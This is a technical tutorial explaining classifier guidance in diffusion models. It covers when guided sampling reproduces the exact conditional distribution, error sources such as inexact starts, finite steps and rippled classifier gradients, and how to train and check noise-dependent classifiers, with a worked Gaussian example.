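# Classifier guidance in diffusion models: why it only approximates the conditional distribution, and how to check the result

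## Diffusion models, scores and classifier guidance

Classifier guidance steers a diffusion model toward data that meet a condition it was not trained on. A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that produces new data, such as images, by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. A model trained on unlabeled animal photographs can produce more of them, but a user cannot request a dog. Classifier guidance adds this option without changing the diffusion model. A second model, the classifier, estimates the probability that a partly denoised picture will turn out to be a dog, and at every step the sampling program nudges the picture in the direction that raises this estimate.

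The diffusion model in this arrangement is the unconditional model. The usual aim is to sample from the conditional distribution p(x | y), the distribution of the data x given the condition y. For example, when y is "dog" and three in ten of the dogs in the collection are asleep, about three in ten of the generated dogs should be too.

### Adding noise and removing it

Training begins by spoiling the data. Take a data point x₀ (an image, a row of a table, a week of temperatures), shrink it slightly, add a little normally distributed noise, and repeat this some thousand times. Sums of normal variables are again normal, so a single formula jumps from the clean point to any stage:

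xₜ = aₜ x₀ + bₜ ε, with aₜ² + bₜ² = 1

Here ε is standard normal noise and t is the noise level, which increases from clean data (a = 1) to pure noise (a close to 0). Adding the noise involves no learning. Strümke and Langseth (2023), in *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models*, derive the formula for students and plot a common schedule, in which the variance of the noise added per step grows from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. Under that schedule, the weight a on the original point is about 0.28 at step 500 and below 0.01 at the end.

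The reverse process has to be learned. Stepping from xₜ to the slightly cleaner xₜ₋₁ requires the distribution of xₜ₋₁ given xₜ. Bayes' rule gives this distribution in principle, but the calculation integrates over the whole data distribution, which is what the model is supposed to learn. If each noising step is small, however, the reverse step is also very nearly normal, so a neural network only has to predict its mean and perhaps its variance.

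In practice the network learns a simpler task, which is to predict the noise. The training program draws a data point, a noise level and some noise ε, combines them using the formula above, and has the network predict ε from the noisy point and the noise level. The loss is the squared error of the prediction. Many different clean points could have led to the same noisy point, and the prediction with the smallest squared error on average is the mean of ε over all of them.

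### The score

That average is closely tied to the score. The score at a given noise level is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data with respect to the data point, ∇ log pₜ(x). It points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the log density. For N(m, v), the normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the score is −(x − m)/v. It points towards the mean, grows with distance from it, and is larger when the distribution is narrow.

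Multiplying a density by a positive constant doesn't change its score, because the logarithm turns the factor into an added constant and the gradient removes it. So we can work with the score without knowing the normalising constant, which is usually infeasible to compute for a complicated distribution.

The score at xₜ is exactly minus the average noise given xₜ, divided by bₜ. So if a network has been trained to predict the noise well, dividing its output by −bₜ gives a good estimate of the score.

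### Two ways of sampling

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, let the noise level run continuously instead of in steps. With noise of the kind described above, the forward process becomes

dx = −½ β x dt + √β dw

where β sets how fast noise enters at each moment and dw is an infinitesimal random kick. An equation of this sort, with a drift and a random part, is a stochastic differential equation (SDE). A theorem of Brian Anderson's from 1982 gives its reversal:

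dx = [−½ β x − β ∇ log pₜ(x)] dt + √β dw

This equation runs from pure noise back to clean data, so dt is negative. Its only unknown is the score. To generate new data, we substitute the network's estimate of the score and simulate the equation numerically from random starting points.

The second way of sampling has no randomness after the starting point. Song and colleagues call it the probability flow ODE (ordinary differential equation):

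dx = [−½ β x − ½ β ∇ log pₜ(x)] dt

The probability flow ODE weights the score half as much as the reverse-time SDE does and has no random noise. A single point takes a different path under the two equations, but the distribution of all the points is the same at every noise level. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes as points drift and diffuse. Many different motions of individual points can satisfy the same Fokker–Planck equation.

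Data from N(0, 1) show the difference. Their score is −x at every noise level. In the ODE the two terms cancel and no point moves, which is correct because the starting noise already follows N(0, 1). In the SDE every point drifts towards zero while random kicks push it about, and the distribution of the points stays N(0, 1).

The ODE maps each starting noise to exactly one output, can be run in both directions, and can be used to compute the density that the model assigns to a given point. Standard numerical solvers also work on it, and Song and colleagues used them to cut the number of network evaluations by more than 90% with no visible effect on their images. The SDE adds fresh noise until the end, so two runs from the same starting noise give different outputs.

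### Steering with a classifier

Conditioning needs one more ingredient, and Bayes' rule supplies it. At each noise level the density of noisy points that meet the condition is pₜ(x | y) = pₜ(x) pₜ(y | x) / p(y). Take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x. The last factor does not depend on x and drops out, and two terms remain, which is all there is to classifier guidance:

guided score = ∇ log pₜ(x) + γ ∇ log pₜ(y | x)

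The first term is the unconditional score. The second is the guidance term multiplied by the guidance scale γ, which equals 1 under Bayes' rule. The guided score replaces the ordinary score in either of the two sampling equations. In a sampler that takes discrete random steps, guidance leaves each step's variance unchanged and shifts its mean by γ times that variance times the guidance term.

The quantity pₜ(y | x) is the probability that the clean point behind a noisy x meets the condition y. Estimating it requires a noise-dependent classifier, which takes both the noisy point and its noise level as input. Often people have only a clean classifier, which is a classifier, rule or likelihood that makes sense only for data without noise, such as an ordinary image classifier or the rule "total spending exceeds 500 euros". Guided sampling yields exactly p(x | y) if the score is exact, the noise-dependent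 classifier is exact at every noise level, and the guidance scale is 1.

The idea dates back to the first diffusion models. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) borrowed from statistical physics the approach of slowly destroying structure and learning to restore it. They also showed how to multiply the learned distribution by a second function r(x), for instance to condition on part of an image. If r is smooth, each reverse step stays Gaussian and its mean shifts by the step's variance times the gradient of log r. In one demonstration, they filled a 100 by 100 pixel hole in a photograph of tree bark by sampling the missing region given the rest.

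Five years later Song and colleagues wrote the conditional version of the reverse SDE, with the classifier's gradient added to the score, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. They trained a classifier on images at many noise levels, with the noise level as an input, and used it to generate images of cars and horses with a model trained without labels.

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) made the method widely known. GANs (generative adversarial networks) were then the leading image generators. The paper compared models using FID, a distance between generated and real images computed from the features of an image-recognition network, where lower is better. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels, the GAN scored 6.95. The diffusion model, which was itself trained with labels, scored 10.94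 without guidance and 4.59 with it, so it beat the GAN only with guidance. In later theoretical work, *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) gives conditions under which a classifier with a low classification error also has a reliable gradient.

### Guidance without a classifier

Most readers will know a closely related method, classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022) proposed it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* because classifier guidance needs an extra model, which generally can't be an existing classifier because it must be trained on noisy data, and because following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on it. By Bayes' rule, the guidance term equals the conditional score minus the unconditional score, so two diffusion models can supply it. In practice, one network learns both scores by training without the label on a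 random share of the examples, typically a tenth. Ho and Salimans state the guidance strength as w, which corresponds to γ = 1 + w here. The drawback is that the condition must be known when the diffusion model is trained, whereas classifier guidance can add new conditions afterward.

### Three things a user may want

People use guidance for different purposes, so an output that is right for one person can be badly wrong for another.

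Some users want the true conditional distribution. For example, a hospital might use a diffusion model to generate artificial patient records, conditioned on "returned within a month". Say 10% of all patients smoke, and 60% of smokers return compared with 20% of non-smokers. Out of every 100 patients, 6 smokers and 18 non-smokers return, so a quarter of returning patients smoke. If the generated records have a different proportion of smokers, they are no use for planning places in a stop-smoking clinic, even if each record looks plausible and describes a returning patient.

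The second possible target is a tilted distribution, with density proportional to p(x) times p(y | x) to the power γ. When γ > 1, it gives more weight than the ordinary conditional distribution to points that clearly meet the condition. In the hospital, γ = 2 would raise the share of smokers from a quarter to a half. That would be a mistake for the clinic, but tilting can be useful in a forecast. For example, a grid operator might generate possible courses of tomorrow's electricity demand, conditioned on a certain line overloading. She may want the severe courses over-represented, because she learns most from them about how the line fails. She can recover the ordinary conditional probabilities by weighting each course with p(y | x) to the power 1 − γ, but only if the samples really follow the tilted density. If they don't, her probabilities will be wrong with no warning, even if the courses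 look severe.

Other users want a result that looks good and meets the condition. Dhariwal and Nichol guided an unlabelled ImageNet model towards the class "Pembroke Welsh corgi". At scale 1, their classifier typically gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but the images did not look like corgis. At scale 10, the probability was close to 100% and the corgis were convincing. The samples became less varied, and recall, which measures how much of the real images' range the samples cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44 across the dataset. That loss doesn't matter to an illustrator who needs one corgi for a children's book. However, an image can meet the condition without being one that people like. Lai and colleagues treat people's preferences as a separate tilt, multiplying the conditional density by a rating of how much people like an image for a given prompt.

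### A Gaussian example

One small case makes it possible to check guidance against exact answers. Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its usual value, and let it follow N(0, 1). A thermometer with an error of variance 1 reads 2. The condition y is that reading, and up to a constant its likelihood is the weight

exp(−(x − 2)²/2)

The constant does not matter, since the gradient of the logarithm removes it. Multiplying the weight by the density of x, which is proportional to exp(−x²/2), gives a density proportional to exp(−x² + 2x − 2). The exponent equals −(x − 1)² − 1, so the true conditional distribution is N(1, 0.5). The best guess lies halfway between the usual temperature and the reading, and the reading has halved the variance. The tilted distribution is N(2γ/(1 + γ), 1/(1 + γ)), which for γ = 2 is roughly N(1.33, 0.33).

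The unconditional model needs no training because its score is known exactly. The noise formula has a² + b² = 1, so adding noise keeps the variance at 1. The noisy data therefore follow N(0, 1) at every noise level, and the unconditional score is always −x. On clean data the guidance term is 2 − x, which moves samples towards the reading. A guided sampler takes a dozen lines of code, and since the unconditional score is exact, any difference beyond chance between the sampler's output and N(1, 0.5) must come from the guidance term, the guidance scale or the numerical steps.

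## When guidance gives the exact conditional distribution

In the Gaussian example, the guidance term for clean data is 2 − x. This term is wrong for noisy points, where a sampler takes almost all of its steps. The correct term follows from an identity that holds at every noise level.

### The identity at one noise level

To produce a noisy point that meets the condition, draw a clean point x₀ from p(x₀ | y) and noise it with xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε. The noising program never looks at y. Once we know x₀, then, y carries no further information about xₜ, and the density of noisy points that meet the condition is

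pₜ(x | y) = ∫ pₜ(x | x₀) p(x₀ | y) dx₀

Bayes' rule on clean data replaces p(x₀ | y) with p(x₀) p(y | x₀) / p(y). The integral now contains pₜ(x | x₀) p(x₀), the joint density of the clean and the noisy point, which also equals pₜ(x) p(x₀ | xₜ = x). Substitute this and move everything that doesn't depend on x₀ outside:

pₜ(x | y) = [pₜ(x) / p(y)] × ∫ p(y | x₀) p(x₀ | xₜ = x) dx₀

The integral equals pₜ(y | x), the average of the clean classifier over all the clean points that could have produced x, with each weighted by its probability given x. Suppose a noisy photograph could have come from three clean ones, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the clean classifier gives these a 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 chance of showing a dog. An exact noise-dependent classifier must return 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.53 for the noisy photograph.

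Taking logarithms and gradients then gives the guided score at γ = 1, as before:

∇ log pₜ(x | y) = ∇ log pₜ(x) + ∇ log pₜ(y | x)

The derivation so far is exact. Lai and colleagues reach the same integral using the same fact as above, that y depends on the noisy point only through the clean one.

Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, give the guidance term a form that is easier to picture:

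∇ log pₜ(y | x) = aₜ/(1 − aₜ²) × (E[x₀ | xₜ = x, y] − E[x₀ | xₜ = x])

The guidance term points from the average of the clean points that could have produced x to the average of those that also meet the condition. Jaiswal and Farooque prove this for yes-or-no conditions, and the same proof steps work for a graded condition such as the thermometer reading. At high noise the two averages nearly coincide and aₜ is small, so the term shrinks. With a model of handwritten digits and the condition "this is a 3", their learned guidance term had an average length of 2.32 at step 100 of 1,000 and 0.225 at step 900.

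### The same result for whole paths

The Doob h-transform describes how a random process, such as a sampler moving between noise levels, behaves when we condition on how it ends. If h is the probability that a process now at x will end in the required way, the conditioned process has the same noise as the original, plus an extra drift equal to the noise variance per unit of time multiplied by ∇ log h.

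In a diffusion model, the process is the sampler, which runs from noise to data, and the required ending is a final sample that satisfies y. So h is pₜ(y | x), and the extra drift in the sampling direction is β ∇ log pₜ(y | x). Using the guided score with γ = 1 in the reverse-time SDE adds exactly this term. Didi, Vargas and colleagues (2023) worked this out for hard conditions in *A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in motif scaffolding*, then extended it to noisy observations. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) treat every conditioning method as a way of approximating h or its gradient in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*.

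The discrete version is easier to check by hand. Uehara and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, reweight each step of the unconditional sampler:

p*(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) = p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) × h(xₜ₋₁) / h(xₜ)

The weights are consistent because h(xₜ) is the average of h(xₜ₋₁) over the possible next points. When the weights are multiplied along a whole path, every intermediate h cancels, leaving p(y | x₀) / h(x_T), where x_T is the starting noise. If the starting points come from the conditional distribution, whose density is p_T(x) h(x) / p(y), h(x_T) cancels too, and the finished points follow p(x₀) p(y | x₀) / p(y) = p(x₀ | y). This holds for steps of any size. If the starting points come from the unconditional distribution, a factor of p(y) / h(x_T) remains and the result is slightly wrong.

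This argument requires randomness. *h-Flow* (2026), a paper on image editing, points out that the h-transform is undefined for a process without noise, because a deterministic step has only one possible outcome and leaves nothing to reweight. In the Gaussian example, no point moves under the probability flow ODE without guidance, so a point that starts at −3 ends at −3, and conditioning on the ending could only mean choosing other starting points.

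For the ODE, the justification is instead the identity, which shows that the guided score is the score of the conditional distribution. A probability flow ODE that uses a distribution's score moves samples through the noisy versions of that distribution. Dhariwal and Nichol also needed this separate argument for DDIM, a deterministic sampler that takes finite steps along the ODE.

### The conditions

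Guidance samples exactly from p(x | y) when the score and the noise-dependent classifier are exact, the guidance scale is 1, the steps are vanishingly small, and the starting points follow p_T(x | y), the conditional distribution at the highest noise level. For the classifier, only the gradient of its logarithm must be exact, so multiplying its output by a constant does not change the result.

An error in the score also makes the term "exact classifier" ambiguous. Jaiswal and Farooque distinguish the probability that a noisy point came from a real data point meeting the condition from the probability that the model, started at that noisy point, will produce a sample that meets it. The two probabilities are equal when the score is exact. Otherwise, guidance conditions the sampler exactly only if it uses the second, and the samples then follow the model's conditional distribution, which differs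 from that of the data.

In the hospital example, 10% of patients smoke. If the diffusion model generates only 5% smokers, then out of 100 generated patients, 3 smokers and 19 non-smokers return within a month. Guidance that exactly matched the model's own conditional distribution would therefore produce about 14% smokers among returning patients, but the true share is 25%. A classifier trained on that model's output cannot reveal this error.

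People often combine two conditions by adding the guidance terms of two classifiers. According to Jaiswal and Farooque, this is exact if the conditions are independent given the noisy point at every noise level. Independence given the clean data is not enough. For example, suppose a second thermometer in the room also reads 2, with its own independent error of variance 1. The readings are independent given the true temperature, but not given only a noisy version of it, because both depend on the true temperature, which is still uncertain. At a = 0.5, the sum of the two separate guidance terms is 43% larger than the correct joint term. On clean data, the sum equals the joint term.

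### Solving the Gaussian example

Write a for aₜ. Given a noisy point x, the clean point behind it follows N(ax, 1 − a²). To obtain pₜ(y | x), average the weight exp(−(x₀ − 2)²/2) over that distribution. Averaging a Gaussian weight over a normal distribution adds their variances, here 1 and 1 − a², so up to a constant

pₜ(y | x) = exp(−(ax − 2)² / (2(2 − a²)))

and the gradient of its logarithm is the exact guidance term:

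a(2 − ax) / (2 − a²)

This gradient is 2 − x on clean data (a = 1) and zero in pure noise (a = 0). Adding the unconditional score, −x, gives 2(a − x)/(2 − a²), which is the score of N(a, 1 − a²/2). Adding noise to the true conditional distribution gives this same distribution, because if x₀ follows N(1, 0.5), then ax₀ + bε has mean a and variance 0.5a² + 1 − a² = 1 − a²/2.

The ODE can also be solved. The unconditional part cancels, as it did without guidance, and only the guidance term moves the points. Using a as the clock, which runs from 0 to 1 during sampling, turns the ODE into

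dx/da = (2 − ax) / (2 − a²)

A point that starts at z then follows

x(a) = a + z √(1 − a²/2)

and ends at 1 + z/√2. Starting points from N(0, 1) therefore end as N(1, 0.5), the correct answer. A start at 0 ends at 1, and starts at 2 and −2 end at about 2.41 and −0.41.

### An inexact start

No real schedule reaches a = 0, so the sampler starts from N(0, 1) at some small a, but the correct starting distribution in this example is N(a, 1 − a²/2). With a = 0.01, the ODE's final mean is too low by 0.007, which hardly matters.

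A schedule that adds too little noise, however, causes an error at the start of sampling. If the common schedule stops halfway, where a is about 0.28, and the sampler starts there from N(0, 1), the ODE ends at N(0.80, 0.52) and the SDE at N(0.96, 0.50). The noise added during SDE sampling removes most of the starting error, while the ODE carries it through to the end.

Jaiswal and Farooque bound the starting error in general. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the clean data and the noisiest data, a measure of how much trace of the original remains. The total variation distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for disjoint ones) between the conditional and the unconditional starting distribution is at most

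√(I/2) / (2 p(y))

and guided sampling can't enlarge it. The probability of the condition stands in the denominator, so the bound is fifty times looser for a condition that 1% of the data meet than for one that half of them meet. A sampler that starts from standard normal noise adds whatever distance remains between that noise and the noisiest real data. Users who guide towards rare events have the most reason to check how small a gets.

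### Finite steps

Dhariwal and Nichol derive the exact conditional transition for a sampler with discrete random steps. It is proportional to the unconditional transition times pₜ(y | xₜ) at the new point xₜ, as in the reweighted step above. Sampling from that product is usually intractable, so they approximate it.

The unconditional step is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v. Dhariwal and Nichol replace log pₜ(y | x) near μ with its tangent line, whose slope is the guidance term g. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function gives another Gaussian with the same variance and its mean shifted by vg. The usual mean shift is therefore a first-order approximation that neglects the curvature of log pₜ(y | x) across the width of the step. Dhariwal and Nichol justify the approximation in the limit of infinitely many steps, where v goes to zero.

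In the Gaussian example, the curve is a parabola with curvature −k, where k = a²/(2 − a²), so the exact step can be computed. It shifts the mean by vg/(1 + vk) and has variance v/(1 + vk). The first-order step makes both the shift and the variance too large by a factor of 1 + vk at every step.

The table shows where the first-order sampler ends if it starts from pure noise, evaluates g at μ, and uses noise levels equally spaced in a².

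| Steps | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.333 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 1.053 | 0.514 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.501 |
| True conditional distribution | 1.000 | 0.500 |

For this spacing, the mean after N steps is exactly 2N/(2N − 1). The score, classifier, scale and start are exact, so the whole discrepancy comes from the tangent line. At 100 steps, the discrepancy would be hard to detect in a few thousand samples.

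Guidance can be less accurate for a hard rule such as "total spending exceeds 500 euros" than for a gentle condition like this one. As the noise disappears, log pₜ(y | x) bends more and more sharply near the threshold, and the last few steps can then be too coarse even if the sampler takes hundreds of steps in total.

With the same ten noise levels, DDIM gets the mean exactly right, but its variance is 0.35 when it should be 0.5. Guidance has little to do with this error, since the same ten steps without guidance give a variance of 0.73 for data whose variance is 1, nearly the same relative loss. If guided samples are too narrow, it is worth running the sampler without guidance before attributing the error to the classifier.

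### Does the identity itself fail?

Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, argue that the decomposition rests on an assumption that does not generally hold. They trace it to a line in Dhariwal and Nichol's proof that defines the noising step given the label as equal to the noising step without it. They ask "why should a conditional denoising process behave identical to an unconditional one?" If the two processes can differ, the conditional sampler and the guided unconditional sampler can differ too, even at scale 1.

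Their test uses one-dimensional data with two classes, each a narrow normal distribution. The classes are centred at ±1 in one data set, ±0.5 in another and ±0.1 in a third. For each data set, they trained a diffusion model that receives the label, and separately an unconditional model and a classifier. They generated 20,000 samples each way, 10,000 per class, from the same initial noise, and recorded the absolute difference between the two sets at every denoising step. The difference was not zero, so they concluded that the decomposition does not hold exactly.

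Zhao and Schwing also ran an experiment on the classes at ±1 in which they changed only the classifier, keeping the initial noise and the unconditional model fixed. With a linear classifier at scale 1, a sizeable share of samples ended in the wrong class, and the paths looked quite different from those with a nonlinear classifier. In the version published at AAAI 2026, they say that the assumption "often fails to hold" and limit their conclusion about sample paths to one-dimensional data.

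The measurements are useful, but they do not support the claim about the identity. They address denoising, whereas the disputed line concerns the noising process, which runs from data to noise. Denoising depends on the label, and the decomposition gives the size of that dependence, but noising does not depend on it because the program that adds the noise never receives the label. The identity would fail if the experiment noised dogs and cats on different schedules or computed the label from the noisy picture, but it does neither.

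Their own data confirm this with a short calculation. Let the classes be equally common and centred at +m and −m, and let s² be the variance of each class after noising. For the class at +m:

unconditional score = −x/s² + (am/s²) tanh(amx/s²)

guidance term = (am/s²) (1 − tanh(amx/s²))

The tanh terms cancel, and the sum is −(x − am)/s², the exact score of the noisy class at +m. This holds at every point and every noise level, however close together the classes are.

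So the gap must come from the learned parts or from the numerical steps. Both sides of the comparison are trained networks, and we can't separate their errors with this experiment. According to the formulas, the label-conditioned model only has to learn a straight line in x. The unconditional model and the classifier each have to learn a tanh curve, which becomes very steep between the classes when the noise is low, and the two curves must cancel. Errors in two separately trained networks won't generally cancel, so we should expect some error to remain near the boundary between the classes. Finite steps probably add to it, since the tangent line approximates log pₜ(y | x) poorly where that curve bends most.

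Zhao and Schwing's linear classifier breaks a condition because it can't be exact. For these data the log-odds of the two classes is linear in x, with slope 2am/s². When m = 1, this slope should rise from nearly 0 in pure noise to 40 or more on clean data. Their classifier feeds x and the noise level into a single linear layer, so it has the same slope at every noise level. An inexact classifier would produce the wrong-class samples. They also cite a two-dimensional data set with tree-shaped classes, where guided samples at scale 1 look different from those of a conditional model, but in the 2025 version they say that they deliberately used a linear classifier that struggles on these data.

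A decisive test would replace the networks with the exact formulas and increase the number of sampling steps. By the identity, the gap should then shrink to zero, as it does in the table above. Until someone runs that test and then swaps the trained networks back in one at a time, the experiment is best read as a measure of how far three small networks, trained for 50,000 to 100,000 steps on very simple data, are from meeting the conditions for exactness.

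## Training a classifier on noisy data

The user usually has to supply the noise-dependent classifier. Its training data are easy to produce, but an accurate guidance term is harder to get, because training makes the classifier's probabilities accurate, whereas the sampler uses their gradient.

### The procedure

Training starts with clean, labelled data, such as patient records that state whether the patient returned within a month. The training program picks a record and a random noise level, then adds noise to the record using the diffusion model's formula. The network receives the noisy record and the noise level and outputs a number q between 0 and 1. The loss compares q with the clean record's label, no matter how much noise was added.

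Training the classifier doesn't involve the diffusion model, so it takes little compute. Jaiswal and Farooque trained a classifier for CIFAR-10 images in about five minutes on one graphics card, and guidance with it raised the sampling time from 0.386 to 0.404 seconds per image. The labels can come from any program that examines clean data. One of Jaiswal and Farooque's rules checked whether more than 5% of an image's pixels were clearly redder than they were green or blue. The program labels the training images once and doesn't run during sampling.

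An ordinary image classifier is a poor substitute for one trained on noisy data. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) reports that classifiers lose accuracy on noise they were not trained on, and that their gradients become unstable.

Most people train with cross-entropy, which is −log q when the condition holds and −log(1 − q) when it doesn't. Squared error, (1 − q)² or q², also works, because both losses have the same minimum. Take the noisy photograph that has a 0.53 chance of showing a dog, and write p for this probability. Over many clean photographs that could have produced it, the average squared error is

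p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest at q = p. The average cross-entropy is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is zero only at q = p. So a flexible enough network with enough data would output pₜ(y | x) at every noise level, although every label it trains on is 0 or 1.

Squared error also works for graded conditions. In the Gaussian example, the label of a clean point is its weight exp(−(x₀ − 2)²/2). The best prediction for a noisy point is the expected weight of the clean point it came from, and the exact guidance term is the gradient of the logarithm of that expected weight.

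The choice between the losses seems to matter little in practice. Jaiswal and Farooque trained two networks of nearly equal size on the same labels, one with each loss, for four conditions on CIFAR-10. At a guidance scale of 5, at least 95.9% of the images met the condition with either network, and the FIDs differed by at most 6.8. Extra loss terms need more care because they can move the minimum. They also tried a penalty on differences between predictions at neighbouring noise levels, which can shift the best prediction by up to 1/11. On handwritten digits, 86.7% of the samples were 3s with squared error alone, compared with 81.3% with their full loss, although results varied by several points between training runs.

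### What the loss does not control

To say how far a classifier is from the exact one, we need the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a yes-or-no condition with true probability p and predicted probability q, it is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL divergence between the true probability p and the classifier's estimate q is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Its average over the noisy points at one noise level is the classifier's KL error at that level. The average cross-entropy equals this error plus the uncertainty that remains even when p is known exactly. For a condition that 25% of the data meet, that uncertainty is 0.56 nats in pure noise, so a classifier with a cross-entropy of 0.56 there has no KL error.

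The KL error depends only on the classifier's values, which can be nearly correct even when its gradient is badly wrong. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu demonstrate this by adding a ripple to an exact classifier. Their data are standard normal in 50 dimensions, and the probability of the condition rises smoothly from 0.2 to 0.8 along the first coordinate x₁. Where this probability is below 0.7, they multiply it by 1 + δ sin(nx₁). The ripple changes the probability by a fraction of at most δ but changes the gradient of its logarithm by about δn cos(nx₁).

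With δ = 1/n, the ripple gets lower and faster as n grows, but its slope stays the same. Between n = 10 and n = 1,000, the KL error fell from about 2×10⁻³ to 2×10⁻⁷, while the mean squared error of the guidance term stayed at about 0.343. This is expected, because cos² averages one half and about 69% of the points that meet the condition lie in the rippled region. With δ = 1/√n, the KL error fell from about 2×10⁻² to 2×10⁻³, while the guidance error rose from about 4 to 300.

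A large gradient error doesn't always ruin the samples. To see why, multiply the exact classifier in the Gaussian example by 1 + δ sin(nx) at every noise level, with n = 100. The 100-step random sampler, which gave a variance of 0.501 with the exact classifier, gives the following:

| Classifier | Mean squared gradient error | Final variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ripple with δ = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
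| Ripple with δ = 0.1 | 50 | 1.4 |

The noise in each step moves a point across whole ripples, so successive errors have random directions and largely cancel. With the steeper ripple, too much error remains, although 1,000 steps would reduce the variance to about 0.62. Suppose the classifier has no ripple but its gradient is 20% too small everywhere. The mean squared error is then at most 0.06 at any noise level, yet the sampler ends near N(0.85, 0.57) instead of N(1, 0.5), because all the errors push samples away from the reading. A low mean squared error therefore doesn't guarantee accurate samples, since the direction of the errors matters as much as their size.

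Overfitting can produce ripples unintentionally. In *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) studied a related method in which a classifier separates real data from a diffusion model's own output, and its gradient corrects the score. Where the two kinds of data overlap, a real point often has a generated one right beside it. A network that has memorised both labels has to switch from "real" to "generated" over a tiny distance, so its gradient there is very large, while the exact gradient is small. For one-dimensional data, they prove that the total gradient error grows without limit as the network fits its training points more confidently. The same should apply to any noise-dependent classifier, particularly at high noise, where the points that meet the condition overlap almost completely with those that don't. Adding fresh noise at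 every training pass makes memorising harder, but the loss on held-out data is still the way to detect overfitting.

Verine and colleagues also prove that a classifier with very low cross-entropy can lead to samples arbitrarily far from the target. I would give this result less weight because the proof uses a formula that equates the divergence of the final samples with the accumulated squared gradient error. This holds only if the corrected score is itself the score of some noised distribution. Noising smooths a distribution, so a score with very fast ripples can't be the score of a noised distribution. In general, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence, and the mild ripple in the table shows how far below that bound the divergence can be.

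### When a low loss is enough

The learned classifier can have ripples because the loss doesn't limit its curvature. The exact classifier has limited curvature because it averages over all the clean points that could have produced a noisy one. If the learned classifier's curvature is similarly limited, a low loss does imply an accurate gradient.

Sahu and colleagues assume that the data are bounded, and that the classifier is twice differentiable with first and second derivatives within the limits that they prove for the exact one. Let ε² be the KL error at a given noise level, d the dimension of the data and p(y) the probability of the condition. Then the mean squared gradient error is at most a constant times

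ε d / (b² p(y))

up to logarithmic factors, where b is the weight of the noise in the noising formula.

The proof defines u as the difference between the exact and the learned log probability. Integration by parts turns the average of |∇u|² into an average of u multiplied by terms that contain first and second derivatives. The smoothness conditions limit those terms to the order of d/b², and a KL error of ε² limits the average size of u to the order of ε/p(y), so the bound is on the order of dε/(p(y)b²). It does not apply to a fast ripple, because the ripple's second derivative, about δn², exceeds any fixed limit as n grows.

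Under this bound, halving the typical gradient error requires reducing the squared error, and therefore ε, by a factor of 4. The KL error must then fall by a factor of 16. Sahu and colleagues prove that no better rate in ε is possible under these assumptions. In their example, the label is independent of the data, so the exact guidance term is zero, and the classifier has a ripple of height ε and wavelength proportional to √ε. The ripple's squared slope is therefore proportional to ε. Because the ripple runs along a single coordinate, the example does not settle whether the factor d is also necessary.

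The theorem is more useful for choosing a classifier than for guaranteeing accurate guidance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so even with ε = 0.01 the product εd is about 30, before applying the constant and dividing by b² and p(y). By comparison, Jaiswal and Farooque's learned guidance term for handwritten digits has a squared length of only about 5 at step 100. Sahu and colleagues also acknowledge that typical deep networks may violate one of their smoothness conditions.

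The factor 1/p(y) describes the worst case, so a rare condition does not necessarily make guidance fail. Jaiswal and Farooque raised the threshold of their red-pixel rule until only 1% of the training images passed, which left 498 positive examples. Without guidance, 1.7% of the model's images passed. With guidance at scale 2, between 95.4% and 99.0% did, depending on the network and the training run. This shows that the gradient led to the right region, but not that the images there appeared in the right proportions.

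Sahu and colleagues tested how a classifier's smoothness affects guidance on MNIST handwritten digits. They trained two noise-dependent classifiers with the same layers but different activation functions, the nonlinear functions between layers. One network used smooth functions (GELU and tanh), and the other used functions with kinks (ReLU and Hardtanh), where the gradient jumps. The classifiers had nearly equal accuracy (0.867 and 0.861) and cross-entropy (0.4013 and 0.4018). A separate classifier, trained on clean digits, recognized the requested digit in more of the samples guided by the smooth network. The smooth network also had smaller gradients, so stronger guidance can't explain its advantage. The comparison covers only one pair of networks, and checking for the correct digit is a weak test of the distribution, since a sampler that drew the same 3 every time would pass. Still, smooth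 activations add very little computation, and I would use them by default.

### Earlier remedies

People who built guided samplers noticed the problem before there was a theory of it, and they tried several fixes. One of them, denoising likelihood score matching (2022), trains the classifier's gradient directly, so that the gradient plus the unconditional score matches the conditional score. The conditional score is unknown, but training can use −ε/b in its place, because the average of −ε/b over the clean points with the right label equals the conditional score. Verine and colleagues use the same substitution to train their real-or-generated classifier, and report better samples than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and two collections of face photographs.

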